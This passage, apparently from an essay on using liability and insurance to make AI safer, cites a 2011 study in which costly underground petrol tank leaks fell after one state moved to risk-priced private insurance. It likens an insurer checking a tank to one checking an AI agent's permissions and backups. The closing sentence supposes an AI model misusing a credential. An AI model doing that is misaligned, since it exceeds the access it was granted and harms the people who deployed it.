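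Patents are also a poor measure of safety, because a fall in patenting may mean that companies abandoned good ideas, bad ones or both. The studies show that liability changes what suppliers do, but not how many accidents it prevented.

Many American petrol stations relied on state funds to pay for cleaning up leaks from underground tanks, and what the funds charged depended little on risk. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, found that costly leaks fell by more than 20% after one state switched to private insurance, which charged more for riskier tanks. An insurer can check a tank's age and material before setting the price, and can check an AI agent's permissions and backups in much the same way. But it needs test results to know how often the model will misuse a credential.
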